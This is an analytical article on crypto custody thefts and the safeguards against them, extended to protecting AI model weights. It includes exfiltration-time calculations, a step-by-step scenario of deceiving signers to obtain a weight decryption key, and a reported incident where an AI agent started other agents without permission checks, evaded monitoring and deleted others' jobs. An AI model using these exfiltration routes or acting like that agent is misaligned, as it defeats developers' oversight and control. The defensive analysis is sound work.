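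A thief who steals one key of a 2-of-5 wallet and never gets a second leaves no trace on the blockchain. The owner may quietly replace the key or never find out. Companies have little reason to announce that an intruder stole only one key. Even Binance, which counted 57 prevented attacks in 2026, did not disclose whether a split key or a second approval had stopped any of them.

Attacks that are only partly stopped get recorded because some money leaves. On 31 October 2026, attackers took about $914,000 from the lending service Sovryn, and a 24-hour withdrawal delay let the team block seven more withdrawals. Ten days later, a limit on the rate of withdrawals stopped $3 million from leaving the exchange Arcus, which had already lost $2.2 million. DefiLlama lists both attacks, but might have listed neither if the delay and the limit had worked from the first withdrawal. The Venus Protocol attack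 of September 2025 did become known, even though quick detection and a governance decision prevented permanent losses, as Catenaa reported.

Missing cases also distort the apparent causes. Suppose there are 100,000 wallets with a 2-of-5 rule. Under the illustrative figures used earlier, each key has a 1% chance of being lost independently, and each wallet has a 0.5% chance of a single event that exposes all five keys.

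| What happens | Number of wallets | Would a list of thefts include it? |
|---|---|---|
| One event exposes every key | 500 | Yes |
| A thief collects two or more keys separately | About 98 | Yes |
| A thief gets exactly one key and is stopped | About 4,800 | Almost never |

A threshold stops thieves who steal keys separately, so the thefts that succeed are mostly those it could never have stopped. The threshold would have stopped about 98% of the thieves who stole keys one at a time, but someone who studied only the successful thefts would find that 84% came from a shared weakness and might conclude that thresholds hardly work. Ten of the fourteen cases in the first table needed one way in or none, and some of that pattern would appear even if every quorum had worked as designed.

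The shared weaknesses are real despite this distortion. A single breach of Bybit's supplier let thieves take $1.46 billion, however many other attacks the 3-of-6 rule had stopped. But nobody can work out from these lists how much safer a split key is than a single one, because they record only losses, not the number of wallets of each kind, the money they held or the attacks they faced. Even a comparison of losses would mislead, because the holders with the most money are the most likely both to split their keys and to attract a state-backed group willing to spend six months on one target.

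## What the custody industry changed, and which thefts the changes would have stopped

Lists of thefts can't show how well a safeguard works, but several cases are documented well enough to check whether a particular safeguard would have stopped the theft. The table does this for the main changes that custodians and their suppliers have made or proposed. It leaves out DMM Bitcoin because nobody has published what its signers saw.

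| Change | Thefts it would probably have stopped | Thefts it would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Readable payloads on the signing device | Radiant; also Bybit, WazirX and Drift if signers refused anything unreadable | KelpDAO, Binance |
| Hash recomputed on a separate machine | Bybit, Radiant, WazirX | KelpDAO, Binance; Drift if its members were misled about the request itself |
| Simulation of the exact payload | Bybit, Radiant, WazirX, Drift | KelpDAO, Binance |
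| Contract guard against delegate calls | Bybit, probably WazirX | Radiant, Drift, KelpDAO, Binance |
| Limits and delays | Drift and KelpDAO, if someone used the delay to check; smaller losses at Ronin and Binance | THORChain; Bybit if the rule looked only at amounts |
| Refusal of EIP-7702 authorisations | None, but a smaller loss at Binance | All the others |
| Smaller hot wallets | None, but a smaller loss at Binance | Bybit, whose money was in a cold wallet |

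### Readable payloads

ERC-7730, a format that Ledger began developing with other wallet companies in 2024, is meant to put into words the kind of encoded instruction that Bybit's signers could not have read. The industry calls this clear signing. It takes four steps:

1. A contract's developers write a description file. It gives the contract's address and blockchain, a short phrase for what each function does, and a label for each value the function takes.
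2. They submit the file to a public registry, where reviewers check it.
3. When someone is about to sign, the wallet looks up the file for the contract named in the payload.
4. The device uses the file to decode the data, and displays something like "Send", "Amount" and "To" with the values beside them.

This would have helped against the Radiant theft, because signers expecting a routine change to token rewards would almost certainly have noticed "Transfer ownership" on the device's screen.

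Clear signing would have protected Bybit only if its signers had refused every payload that the device could not translate. The thieves had placed their own contract on Ethereum three days earlier, so it would have had no description file and the device would have shown the raw data. A thief could also deceive the registry's reviewers into accepting a file that gives a harmful function an innocent label. An accurate file can also become wrong if the contract's owners later replace the code behind the same address.

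Most of the work falls to developers, who have to write and update a file for every contract. Until a contract has its file, a custodian that refuses unreadable payloads can't use it. Ledger promised in December 2023 to end blind signing on its devices by June 2024. The signers at WazirX, Radiant and Bybit all approved malicious transactions on Ledger devices after that date.

### Recomputing the hash

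Nobody can read a hash, but anyone can compare two of them. In a Safe, the message that each owner signs has ten fields: the recipient, the amount, the data, the type of call, five settings for fees and refunds, and the serial number. A signer can check it as follows:

1. On a separate computer, enter the ten values from the company's own record of the transfer and hash them.
2. Hash the number of the blockchain together with the wallet's address, so that the signature will be valid only for that wallet.
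3. Combine the two results and hash them again. This is the transaction hash that the owner's key signs.
4. Compare it with the hardware wallet's screen. Some models show the final hash, and others show the two that go into it.

An open-source script by a developer known as pcaversaccio does the calculation, so each signer needs a second computer and a few minutes to do the check. Drift now requires its signers to check transactions outside the main signing interface.

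The signer has to compare all 64 hexadecimal digits of the hash, but a busy person may look only at the first four and the last four. A thief can match those eight by trying about 4.3 billion (16⁸) versions of the malicious transaction, for example by varying its computing limit. A graphics card can do that in minutes, but no computer can match all 64 digits.

Even a full match proves only that the device received the payload the signer had in mind. If Drift's council members were persuaded to approve a harmful request, the hash of that request would have matched. Air-gapped signing, which uses a computer that never connects to a network, has the same limitation. Trail of Bits recommended it on the day of the Bybit theft, and it does keep a thief away from the key. But somebody still has to carry the payload to the machine, and the machine can't check whether it is the right one.

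A hot wallet also sends too many transactions for the check to be feasible. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, counted 18.9 million outgoing transactions from Binance 14, the Ethereum wallet at the centre of the Binance theft.

### Simulating the transaction

A simulator runs a transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state and lists what would change. The Radiant theft showed that the simulator has to use the same payload that the device will sign, which signers can check by comparing hashes. It also has to run outside the signing page, since an attacker who controls the page can falsify the result.

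The simulator must also report changes to the wallet's storage, not just its balances. Bybit's altered transaction moved no ether, so a list of balance changes would have shown no loss. A list that included storage changes would have shown a new value in slot 0, where the wallet keeps the address of the contract that sets its rules.

Simulation is quick, but it shows only what a transaction would do at the moment the simulation runs. A contract's author can include a switch and flip it between the simulation and the transaction, changing what the transaction does. Drift's signers faced a longer gap, because the thieves held at least one approval for about two days before using it. At KelpDAO, a simulation would have shown the bridge releasing tokens to a user, which was its normal function.

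### A guard against delegate calls

Readable screens, hash checks and simulations only work if a person notices a problem and refuses to sign. A Safe can also use a guard, a contract that checks each transaction automatically before it runs. To forbid delegate calls, the owners register a guard that rejects them. The Safe then sends the guard the details of every transaction the owners approve. If the call type is 1, which means a delegate call, the guard raises an error and the Safe cancels the transaction, however many valid signatures it has.

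The guard reads the payload that has reached the blockchain, so a falsified web page doesn't affect its check. It would have stopped the Bybit theft even though all three signers had been deceived. It would probably have stopped the WazirX theft too, because those thieves also replaced the wallet's rules. It would not have stopped the Radiant theft, because an ordinary call is enough to transfer control of a separate contract.

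A guard that blocks delegate calls also complicates batch payments. Safe usually combines several payments into one approval through a delegate call to a helper contract, so the guard needs an exception for the helper. One of the helper's two versions allows further delegate calls inside the batch, and a guard that exempted that version would allow the same attack. Safe introduced guards in version 1.3.0 of its contract, and Bybit's wallet ran an earlier version, so Bybit would have had to upgrade first. A faulty guard that rejects everything would lock the owners out, as the deletion of Parity's library did.

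The owners who install a guard can remove it with an ordinary call. Thieves who controlled the signing page could have obtained signatures for the removal one day and for the takeover the next. A better guard would also block its own removal until a waiting period had passed, giving somebody a chance to see the request on the public ledger.

### Approved addresses, limits and delays

A withdrawal limit works only if the thief can't bypass whatever enforces it. Ronin's thieves had enough signatures to order any withdrawal, so a limit in the validators' software might not have stopped them. The limits Ronin added in June 2022 are in the bridge's contract on Ethereum, so they apply even to a thief with every key. THORChain's thief rebuilt a vault's key and signed alone, which would have bypassed any rule the other validators applied before signing.

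A list of approved addresses suits a company that pays the same few recipients. WazirX's list failed because the software checked a description of the transaction instead of the payload. An exchange can't use such a list for ordinary withdrawals, because customers choose where their money goes, but it could require that any payment above, say, $10 million go to an address that had been on the list for at least a day. That rule would have blocked the single payment of 18,270 bitcoin that left Binance.

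The thieves had been on the wallet engineers' computers since 20 October. If those computers could edit the list, the thieves could have added their own addresses and waited. They could also have used a script to split $6.34 billion into 634 payments of $10 million. The list therefore needs separate administrators and a cap on total payments.

Limits and delays also have the best evidence of effectiveness. Ronin's cap on single withdrawals kept its August 2024 loss to about 1.4% of what the bridge held. Delays or rate limits saved money at Sovryn and Arcus, and held back some of Drift's money at Wormhole. No comparable evidence exists for clear signing or hash checks, and it would be hard to collect because a signer who notices a bad hash and refuses to sign leaves no record on the ledger.

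Honest customers have to wait too. Dan Caspi, a co-founder of Hypernative, which sells systems that watch for attacks, argued for accepting the wait in The Business Times' *Binance hackers weaponised feature that makes crypto wallets easier to use*: "In an attack, the defender wants to slow the attacker down."

### Refusing EIP-7702 authorisations

The thieves who robbed Binance used an Ethereum feature called EIP-7702 to put a hot wallet under their own code. An Ethereum account has no setting that turns the feature off, so the signer has to reject any authorisation to use it. Ethereum puts the byte 5 in front of an authorisation before hashing it, and payments begin with other values. A signer that receives the whole message, not only its hash, can therefore recognise an authorisation by its first byte.

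This costs an exchange almost nothing unless it uses the feature itself, for example to combine payments or let another account pay the fees.

According to The Business Times, the thieves paid about $15 in fees to set up the delegation and used it to take roughly $3.6 billion, of which $2.5 billion went in a single transaction. That transaction carried more than 60 kinds of token, and without the delegation each would have needed its own signature. But $1.6 billion of it was USDT and another $450 million or so, at September's price, was ether, so two ordinary transfers would have moved about four-fifths of that $2.5 billion. Preventing the delegation would more likely have saved the other $1.1 billion, which the thieves took later under the same permission, because Binance might have been able to cut them off by closing the signing service.

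The delegation was on the public ledger for three and a half minutes before the thieves used it. An alarm on any delegation by a hot wallet would have given Binance that much warning for this wallet, although the bitcoin and XRP were already gone. The security company Blockaid says it raised an alarm less than two minutes after the sweep, in an account published in Chinese in FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026). Blockaid's software took 11 minutes to produce an explanation, which partly blamed a leaked key. Binance says it has found no evidence of a leak.

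Even with a perfect alarm, Binance would still have had to cancel the delegation. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) reports that the cancellation was delayed partly because Binance's wallets used MPC. An exchange can't avoid such a delay by signing a single cancellation in advance, because the cancellation must include the wallet's current transaction counter, which goes up with every payment to a customer.

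### Smaller hot wallets

The most direct way to limit a theft from a hot wallet is to keep less in it. MEXC, an exchange that republishes industry news, reported that the South Korean exchange Upbit would keep 99% of customers' assets in cold wallets after a theft in November 2025. South Korea legally requires at least 80%, and Japan 95%. Upbit already kept 98.33% offline, so the change would cut its hot-wallet exposure from 1.67% to 1%, a reduction of about two-fifths, rather than eliminate it as the report claimed.

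Binance lost about 4.4% of its holdings, by The Block's estimate. If it had kept only 1% in hot wallets, the thieves could have taken at most about $1.4 billion, still close to the Bybit loss. But customers withdrew money so quickly after Binance reopened that the same 1% would have run out in less than four hours, even counting the roughly $1 billion deposited in the first 9.5 hours.

Smaller hot wallets would have needed refilling from cold storage two or three times in a working day, with customers waiting. Each refill gives thieves another chance to show tired signers a false payload. Bybit's signers were moving money out of a cold wallet when thieves deceived them. But refills should go only to the exchange's own hot wallets, so a short list of approved addresses works well for these transfers.

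Coinbase responded to the Binance theft within about a day by adjusting the systems that store its keys offline, "solely out of an abundance of caution", according to AsiaOne's *Crypto exchanges call for quick moves to bolster defences after Binance heist* (2026). The Binance thieves had gone through an online signing service, not offline storage.

### What Binance repaired

According to Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, the exchange's first precautions were to suspend deposits and withdrawals, revoke the delegation and call in law enforcement. By 3 November, according to Mynavi News, it had rebuilt the compromised wallet systems in a new environment, replaced the affected computers, cancelled credentials and tokens, and inspected employees' devices. It planned to add AI-based detection of unusual activity and better protection for its development systems.

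Much of this closes the routes that the thieves used, but a similar repair in June had not kept the same attackers out. The change to the risk controls in the wallet services is more important, because it could stop an intruder who finds a new way in. Binance has not said whether those controls are now in the signer, or whether the signer refuses delegations.

The repairs were slow for some customers. On 6 November, Smith (2026) reported in *Binance Targets Nov. 13 Withdrawal Restart for Six Tokens* that holders of Litecoin and five other tokens would have to wait another week to withdraw, until about two weeks after the theft.

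Other exchanges had little time to learn from it. On 2 November Mercado Bitcoin, Brazil's largest exchange, suspended deposits and withdrawals. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* (2026) puts the loss at about $49 million, taken from hot wallets on at least ten blockchains in roughly 25 minutes. Four days is not long enough to rebuild a signing system. But Donnelly writes that Bitget lost $387 million "the same way" in September, and the five weeks that followed might have been enough to add a cap. His comparison is provisional because he made it the day after the Binance theft, before Binance had published its findings.

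### Regulators and standards

Japan's Financial Services Agency had begun to tighten its expectations before any of this. In April 2026 it published a *Policy for Strengthening Cybersecurity in Crypto-Asset Exchange Services*. In June, a research paper it had commissioned from Deloitte Tohmatsu proposed how to build on the policy when the agency revises its supervisory guidelines. The paper does not represent the agency's official view.

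Deloitte Tohmatsu compared the methods of recent thieves with existing guidelines, including Japan's own and those of the US standards institute NIST. It found that the guidelines already covered the main weaknesses, and that exchanges needed to work out in more detail what the guidelines meant for their own wallets, suppliers and keys. It set five priorities:

- managing the risk from outside suppliers
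- preventing anyone from inserting malicious code or tampering with programs
- preventing unauthorised transfers
- securing smart contracts and decentralised services
- making better use of outside assessments

The paper's most useful advice is that an exchange relying on a supplier for signing or withdrawals should assume that a breach at the supplier can reach the exchange's own customers. The exchange should therefore have its own protections, such as extra approvals, usage limits, automatic suspension and an alternative to switch to. Bybit had no such protection against a falsified page from Safe. The paper also named signing services among attackers' targets, four months before the Binance theft. But a Japanese rule binds only exchanges that Japan supervises, so it would not cover Bybit, which is in Dubai, or Safe, which is not an exchange.

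The CryptoCurrency Security Standard, maintained by an industry body called the CryptoCurrency Certification Consortium, is voluntary and applies anywhere. It grades how an organisation handles keys at three levels. It requires keys to be kept in different places and, at the top level, by different organisations. It also requires a check of each payment's destination and amount before a key is used. Spreading Ronin's keys among several organisations would have stopped its thieves. The payment check would have helped less at Bybit, where the page showed the signers the correct destination and amount.

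A certificate also describes a company only as it was on the day of the assessment. Deloitte Tohmatsu advises exchanges that rely on one to check its date, its scope, what it excluded, who did the work and whether the company fixed the problems found. The security firm SlowMist says in a sales brochure that the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau acknowledged its audit report on Bitget during licensing in 2020. That report could not have covered the systems thieves broke into six years later.

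### Advice from firms that sell the remedy

The brochure also lists Binance among the companies SlowMist has worked with, and advertises audits, monitoring and the tracing of stolen funds. Deloitte Tohmatsu, a consultancy, thanks Fireblocks, Thales and Dfns for interviews, and all three sell key-management products. Trail of Bits ended its account of the Bybit theft by urging companies to assess their risks with a framework it had published, and to hire security teams with experience of state-backed attackers.

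These firms see more thefts up close than anyone else, and much of their advice is sound, but each recommendation should still be checked against the cases. Trail of Bits listed intrusion-detection software on employees' computers as an essential control. Such software was running at both LayerZero and Binance and missed the malware. Trail of Bits also recommended rehearsing the response to an attack, which could have helped Binance on the night it had to work out how to cancel the delegation.

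Several of the changes that would have been most effective in these cases need no new product. A signer can use a free script to check a whole hash, a Safe's owners can forbid delegate calls, and an exchange can program its own signer to reject authorisations and cap the total it pays out in an hour. The main drawbacks are slower payments, the staff time needed to maintain the rules, and the risk that a badly written rule blocks an honest withdrawal.

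## What these failures do and do not teach about guarding AI model weights

AI developers guard their model weights with some of the tools that cryptocurrency custodians use, including second approvals, short-lived access and limits on outbound transfers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published descriptions of their controls. Stealing cryptocurrency means moving a balance, while stealing weights means copying a very large file, and this difference determines which lessons from the thefts carry over.

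### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they do

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Employees' computers run only software on an approved list, and the network limits how fast data can leave the places where the weights are stored. Anthropic considered the network limit the most experimental control. It also said it still had exceptions and bypasses to reduce.

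By February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* listed ten notable controls. For example, privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject commands from outside approved network locations even if the credentials are valid. The next report, in August, listed the same ten, according to a security researcher's commentary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of them and did not say which.

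OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requires approval from more than one person, logs access and restricts by default what the systems running its models can send out. The descriptions are short because OpenAI wrote the document to meet a Californian law and a European code of practice. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* had already reported time-limited access for researchers and multi-party approval for access to unreleased weights. Digital Watch's *OpenAI locks down operations after DeepSeek model concerns* reports that in 2025 OpenAI added fingerprint scans, offline servers and a ban on using the internet without approval, in response to suspicions that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a rival model on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

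Anthropic says its protections are meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and most other non-state attackers. They are not meant to stop state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, or "sophisticated insiders", its term for anyone with lasting access to systems that process weights or the right to request temporary access. The North Korean groups blamed for the Ronin, Bybit and Binance thefts picked their victims and prepared for weeks or months, so an attack by them on Anthropic would be excluded. So would a theft by any employee entitled to make a request under the two-person rule. The rule is therefore mainly a defence against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. rud.is reports that Anthropic says no leading AI developer can yet stop the excluded attackers.

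### The RAND report and what followed it

The earlier framework for this work is a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, following an interim version in 2023. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive was a co-author, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report identifies 38 ways to attack weights and estimates which attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, could carry out each one. It sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and suggests benchmarks for them.

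Developers have adopted the framework's language more readily than its higher levels. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to what its models can do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that SL4 became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them. GovAI's first reaction was "rather negative", although it noted that Anthropic was not lowering any existing protection.

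The new policy also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public, nonbinding list of goals. In it, Anthropic writes that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link" and aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements by July 2027. In May 2026 it was sceptical that it could move its work to isolated networks within a year or two. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the physical security these environments would need, and has since added goals for its data centres.

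### What a quorum can do after it has approved

Several parties can share a decryption key much as they share a signing key, and the project described in NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* covers both. But decryption reveals the secret itself, whereas signing produces one signature on one payload.

A developer would normally encrypt a model in two layers. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes:

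1. Software encrypts the weights with a data key, a random number of 32 bytes.
2. A master key encrypts the data key, and the developer stores the encrypted data key beside the weights.
3. When a server starts, it asks the holders of the master key to decrypt the data key. If five parties hold shares and any three are enough, three of them each process the encrypted data key with their own share.
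4. The server combines their answers, obtains the data key, and decrypts the weights into its memory.

Nobody has assembled the master key, and a thief with two shares learns nothing. But the server now has the data key and the weights. A Safe's owners have to approve every payment, whereas these five parties approve once and the server can then use the weights for months. An intruder on that server can copy what is in memory without their approval. Harmony's encrypted keys had the same weakness, because the signing program needed them decrypted.

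The number of servers makes this worse. If a developer runs a model on 10,000 servers and each restarts once a month, the key holders get about 333 requests a day, or one about every four minutes. People can't examine each request properly, so the developer will probably automate the approvals. A weight key for a busy service then works like a hot wallet, and whoever can send convincing requests to the approval software can obtain the key, as the Binance thieves obtained signatures. Human approval is practical for a model in storage, which perhaps a few people need each month.

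Cryptographers can in principle keep the quorum involved for longer. NIST's project also covers fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a machine compute on data that stays encrypted but is still far too slow to replace ordinary computation for large models.

Stolen cryptocurrency also leaves a shortage that somebody eventually notices, as happened at Ronin, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place. One incident in Anthropic's August report shows that detection can depend on visible damage. rud.is recounts that an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and old instructions made it start other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. The company found out because one agent deleted many other people's jobs. If that agent had only copied files, the company might not have noticed.

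Nobody can freeze or cancel a stolen copy of the weights, either. Issuers could freeze some of what Binance lost because the thieves still depended on those issuers. Someone with a copy of the weights needs only computers powerful enough to run them. A custodian who suspects a leak can move the money to a new key, but a developer who re-encrypts its weights protects only the copies it still controls. A thief who took an encrypted copy earlier can still open it with the old data key.

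### What the size of the weights buys

A private key of 32 bytes leaves a network in an instant. Weights take much longer, which is why both companies limit outgoing data. The time in seconds is

t = 8 · S / r

where S is the size in bytes, r is the speed in bits per second and the 8 converts bytes to bits. For 2 terabytes, 8 × S is 16 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second that takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. At 10 gigabits per second it takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

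A thief can shorten this by storing each number less precisely, though this loses some quality. The last column shows the result if the file shrinks to a quarter of its original size.

| Outgoing speed | 2 terabytes | 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |

The delay helps only if somebody notices and reacts in time. Rearranging the formula gives the highest transfer speed at which a 2-terabyte copy would still be unfinished when the defender acts. The delays below come from the custody thefts.

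| Delay before the victim noticed or acted | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes (Binance's first alert) | 18 Gbit/s |
| 3 hours 46 minutes (Binance's cancellation of the delegation) | 1.2 Gbit/s |
| 6 days (Ronin) | 31 Mbit/s |
| 5 weeks (the malware at Radiant) | 5 Mbit/s |

A developer that reacts as slowly as Ronin would therefore need a very low limit, which may be feasible for a service that sends out text. A site that produces a million tokens (word fragments) a second, at about four bytes each, sends about 32 Mbit/s of text, plus formatting and addressing overhead. A thief who hid the weights in a tenth of that traffic would need 58 days to send them out. Research clusters are harder to restrict because their staff move large files for legitimate reasons.

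The limit has to cover a site's total traffic, because if it applied to each machine separately, twenty machines sending 100 Mbit/s each could export the weights in just over two hours. It also has to cover every route out. Someone who controls a cloud account, as Multichain's chief executive did, may be able to copy a disk inside the provider's network without crossing the developer's limit. Anthropic addresses this by preventing weights from being written to storage outside its perimeter. A network limit can't stop someone from carrying out a drive, and 2 terabytes fits on a pocket-sized one.

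Model weights are harder to steal because the files are so large, but the data key that decrypts them is only 32 bytes. A thief who already has an encrypted copy, perhaps from a backup that people thought harmless because it was encrypted, needs to get only the key out. Encrypted copies therefore need the same limits as readable ones.

### A deceived key-release request

Attested hardware is meant to reduce the risk of losing control of model weights once they are decrypted. Attestation is a signed statement from a computer's chips about what hardware, firmware and software they are running. OpenAI announced plans for such trusted computing on AI chips in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's list of ten controls mentions it. Anthropic has built a related prototype that checks that a model's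 outputs come from a particular set of weights, which helps against tampering but not against copying.

NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips, publishes a design for releasing keys this way. In its *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model's owner encrypts the weights, signs the software image that will run them and writes a policy stating which images and hardware may receive the key. The data centre's operator then starts a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the rest of the computer can't read. *Required Capabilities* requires the key service to release the key only if the machine's evidence matches the policy and contains a fresh random number from the checker, so that nobody can replay old evidence.

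Attackers now have reason to target the policy. A developer might have five security officers who each hold a signing key, and a key service that accepts a policy change if any three of them sign it. An engineer asks the officers to approve version 4.2 of the server software, but intruders have altered the web page where the officers review requests, as happened to Bybit's signers.

| Field | What the page shows | What the officers sign |
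|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Add server image 4.2 | Add server image 4.2 |
| Fingerprint of the image | 3f9c…a210 | b71e…04dd |
| Machines allowed | 64 named servers | Any machine with approved chips |
| Expires | In 24 hours | Never |

The theft then proceeds without breaking any cryptography:

1. Three officers approve the change, and the key service finds three valid signatures.
2. The intruders start a machine of their own with the right kind of chip. It runs their image, whose fingerprint is b71e…04dd.
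3. The chips report truthfully that the hardware is genuine and that this image is running. The random number is fresh.
4. The key service compares the report with the policy, finds a match and releases the data key.
5. The intruders' software decrypts an encrypted copy that they took earlier, and saves the result to disk.

As intended, attestation proved that the machine was running the software named in the policy. The developer's limits on outgoing traffic did not apply in the last step, because the weights became readable on the intruders' computer.

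An officer could have exposed the change by building version 4.2 on a separate computer and comparing every digit of its fingerprint with the signing device's. This works only if developers have arranged for the same source code to always produce an identical image. It would still fail if the intruders had put their code into the source that the officers built from, because every honest build would then have the same malicious fingerprint as the device. KelpDAO's verifier had the same problem with its data. At least one officer should get the code from a different place than the others.

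The signing device should also show the other fields in words. Someone who can't interpret a fingerprint could still notice that "any machine" or "never" is suspicious. The key service could refuse both values and delay every policy change by a day. That delay would be tolerable for policy changes, which are rare, but not for server restarts.

Anthropic's two-person rule raises a similar question on a smaller scale, because the second person sees a written justification for the access. At WazirX, the vendor's software approved a description that differed from the payload. An approver should also see which model the permission opens, which account and machine will use it, where the data may go and when the access ends. These details should come from the system that will grant the access, not from the requester's form.

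### Counting administrators

Splitting a key into five shares gives its full protection only if nobody can reach several shares at once. The table applies this test, drawn from the Ronin and Multichain thefts, to a key protecting model weights that can be used with any three of its five shares.

| Who has the five shares | Administrators a thief has to get past |
|---|---|
| Five servers in one cloud account | 1 |
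| Five employees whose laptops one IT team manages | 1 |
| Two at the developer, two at its cloud provider, one at an auditor | 2 |
| Five unconnected organisations | 3 |

Some good security measures lower this count. Anthropic lets only company-managed devices log in to systems that hold weights, and those devices can run only approved programs. This shuts out many attackers, but someone who took over the device management system or the list of approved programs might be able to run software on every approver's computer at once. According to Chainflip, its validators shared a weakness of this kind. A few approvers could use devices that a different team administers.

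Weight security also depends on the companies that own the computers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online post, argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its computing providers, and that spies inside those providers could probably defeat Anthropic's security. An Anthropic employee suggested the opposite in a public discussion, but said they did not know every detail of how the company checks its partners. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people and approval for access. OpenAI promised in 2025 that nobody would gain access in its partner-country projects without its direct approval. Providers agree to follow these rules, but outsiders can't check whether they do. Attested hardware would reduce the need to trust the provider, but the developer would depend on the chip maker's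 keys and firmware instead.

### Exceptions and temporary access

A permission that the Axie DAO had forgotten gave Ronin's thieves their fifth signature. Anthropic's permissions to access its model weights expire automatically, so nobody has to remember to revoke them. But expiry can't recover what someone copied while the permission was valid, so each permission should also limit how much its holder can read.

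Under hourly logins, a stolen session is useful for less time than it was under Safe's twelve-hour rule. Rejecting commands from unknown networks would also have hindered Safe's attackers. Neither measure is enough if malware stays on an employee's computer, because it can wait for the next login and send its commands from there. The approved-software list is meant to keep such malware off. But the Binance and Safe intruders got in through projects that developers ran themselves, and an approved programming tool may run a malicious project as readily as a harmless one. Anthropic claims only that its software controls block less sophisticated malware.

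The August report also describes an exception that lasted too long, though it did not involve weights. For eleven months, according to rud.is, a setting switched off the filters against biological misuse for about 50,000 contractors who rated Claude's answers. It also switched off the record of what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse. An exception to a weight control should have an end date and should never disable its own log.

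### Limits at the key, and a rehearsed shutdown

The equivalent of Binance's signing service would be a key service that trusts the deployment software to request keys only for legitimate servers. A better service would check the evidence itself and limit how many keys it releases. If the developer has 10,000 servers and each restarts once a month, a service that has released 2,000 keys in an hour should stop until a person approves more. Different people should administer the limit and the deployment software, since the Binance intruders had permission to deploy programs.

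Refusing when a check fails can interrupt service to customers, because no server can start if the system that verifies the evidence breaks down. LayerZero had designed its verifier to avoid such interruptions, and KelpDAO's thieves exploited that design. A developer can limit the damage from a breakdown by running a second verification system with its own administrators, as long as nobody can switch both off with one login.

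Binance needed a rehearsed procedure for cancelling one delegation. A developer that discovers an intruder near its weights has more to do:

1. Cut the outgoing connections of the affected machines, since every minute of delay may let more of the file out.
2. Stop the key service from releasing keys to any new server.
3. Shut down or isolate the machines that already hold the weights, because cancelling a key does not clear it from their memory.
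4. Create new data keys, encrypt the stored weights again and delete the old encrypted copies, including backups and those at partners.
5. Work out from the network records how much data left, and assume the worst if the records are incomplete.

The third step cuts off paying customers' access to the model, so the staff on duty need authority to do it without waiting for an executive. A practice run would show whether they can complete the first three steps before an attacker could finish copying out the weights. If outgoing traffic can reach 10 Gbit/s, they have less than half an hour from when the copying starts, including any time before the alarm.

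### How much of the risk a split key addresses

Sceptics can argue that these lessons concern a small part of the problem. Weights have to be readable wherever a model runs, which may be on thousands of machines. Many of RAND's 38 kinds of attack would not involve a key. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directed the RAND work, says that computer systems have millions of components and that their owners have never heard of about 98% of them. Many of these components could each defeat the security. Splitting the master key among five people does not protect against a flaw in the software that serves the model, or against a technician who can reach the machine.

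The cryptocurrency thefts support this view, because most of the losses came from cases in which nobody has shown that a key left its holder. Weights are more exposed than those keys were, because the purpose of a weight key is to put the weights in the memory of many computers.

But the number of attack routes does not measure how much risk each one carries, and split keys protect against some serious ones. A developer stores weights in backups, in older versions, at partners' sites and in models it has not released yet. These copies are useless to a thief without a key. With an ordinary key service, one administrator may be able to open every copy, and so may anyone who deceives or bribes that administrator. Splitting the key among separate organisations is one of the few controls that would stop such an insider, and Anthropic's current protections do not cover that threat.

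A quorum can't examine each of 333 server restarts a day, but it can examine a change to the list of approved images, a transfer of weights to a new partner or an increase in the limit on outgoing traffic. These changes are rare, and each can undo several other protections. A developer with a limited number of careful people would gain more from assigning them to these changes than to routine releases, provided that the systems that enforce the rules reject any change without their signatures.

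### Has anyone split a weight key?

No AI laboratory appears to have publicly reported splitting the keys that protect its weights. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe requiring approval from more than one person, which is a rule in software. An administrator who can change or bypass that software can get the weights without the second person. Using a split key mathematically requires the second person's share, even if someone changes or bypasses the software. Neither company's description rules out a split key behind the approval rule. Anthropic removed part of its description of two-person access from the February report for public safety reasons, and a company that had split its keys might prefer not to tell thieves how.

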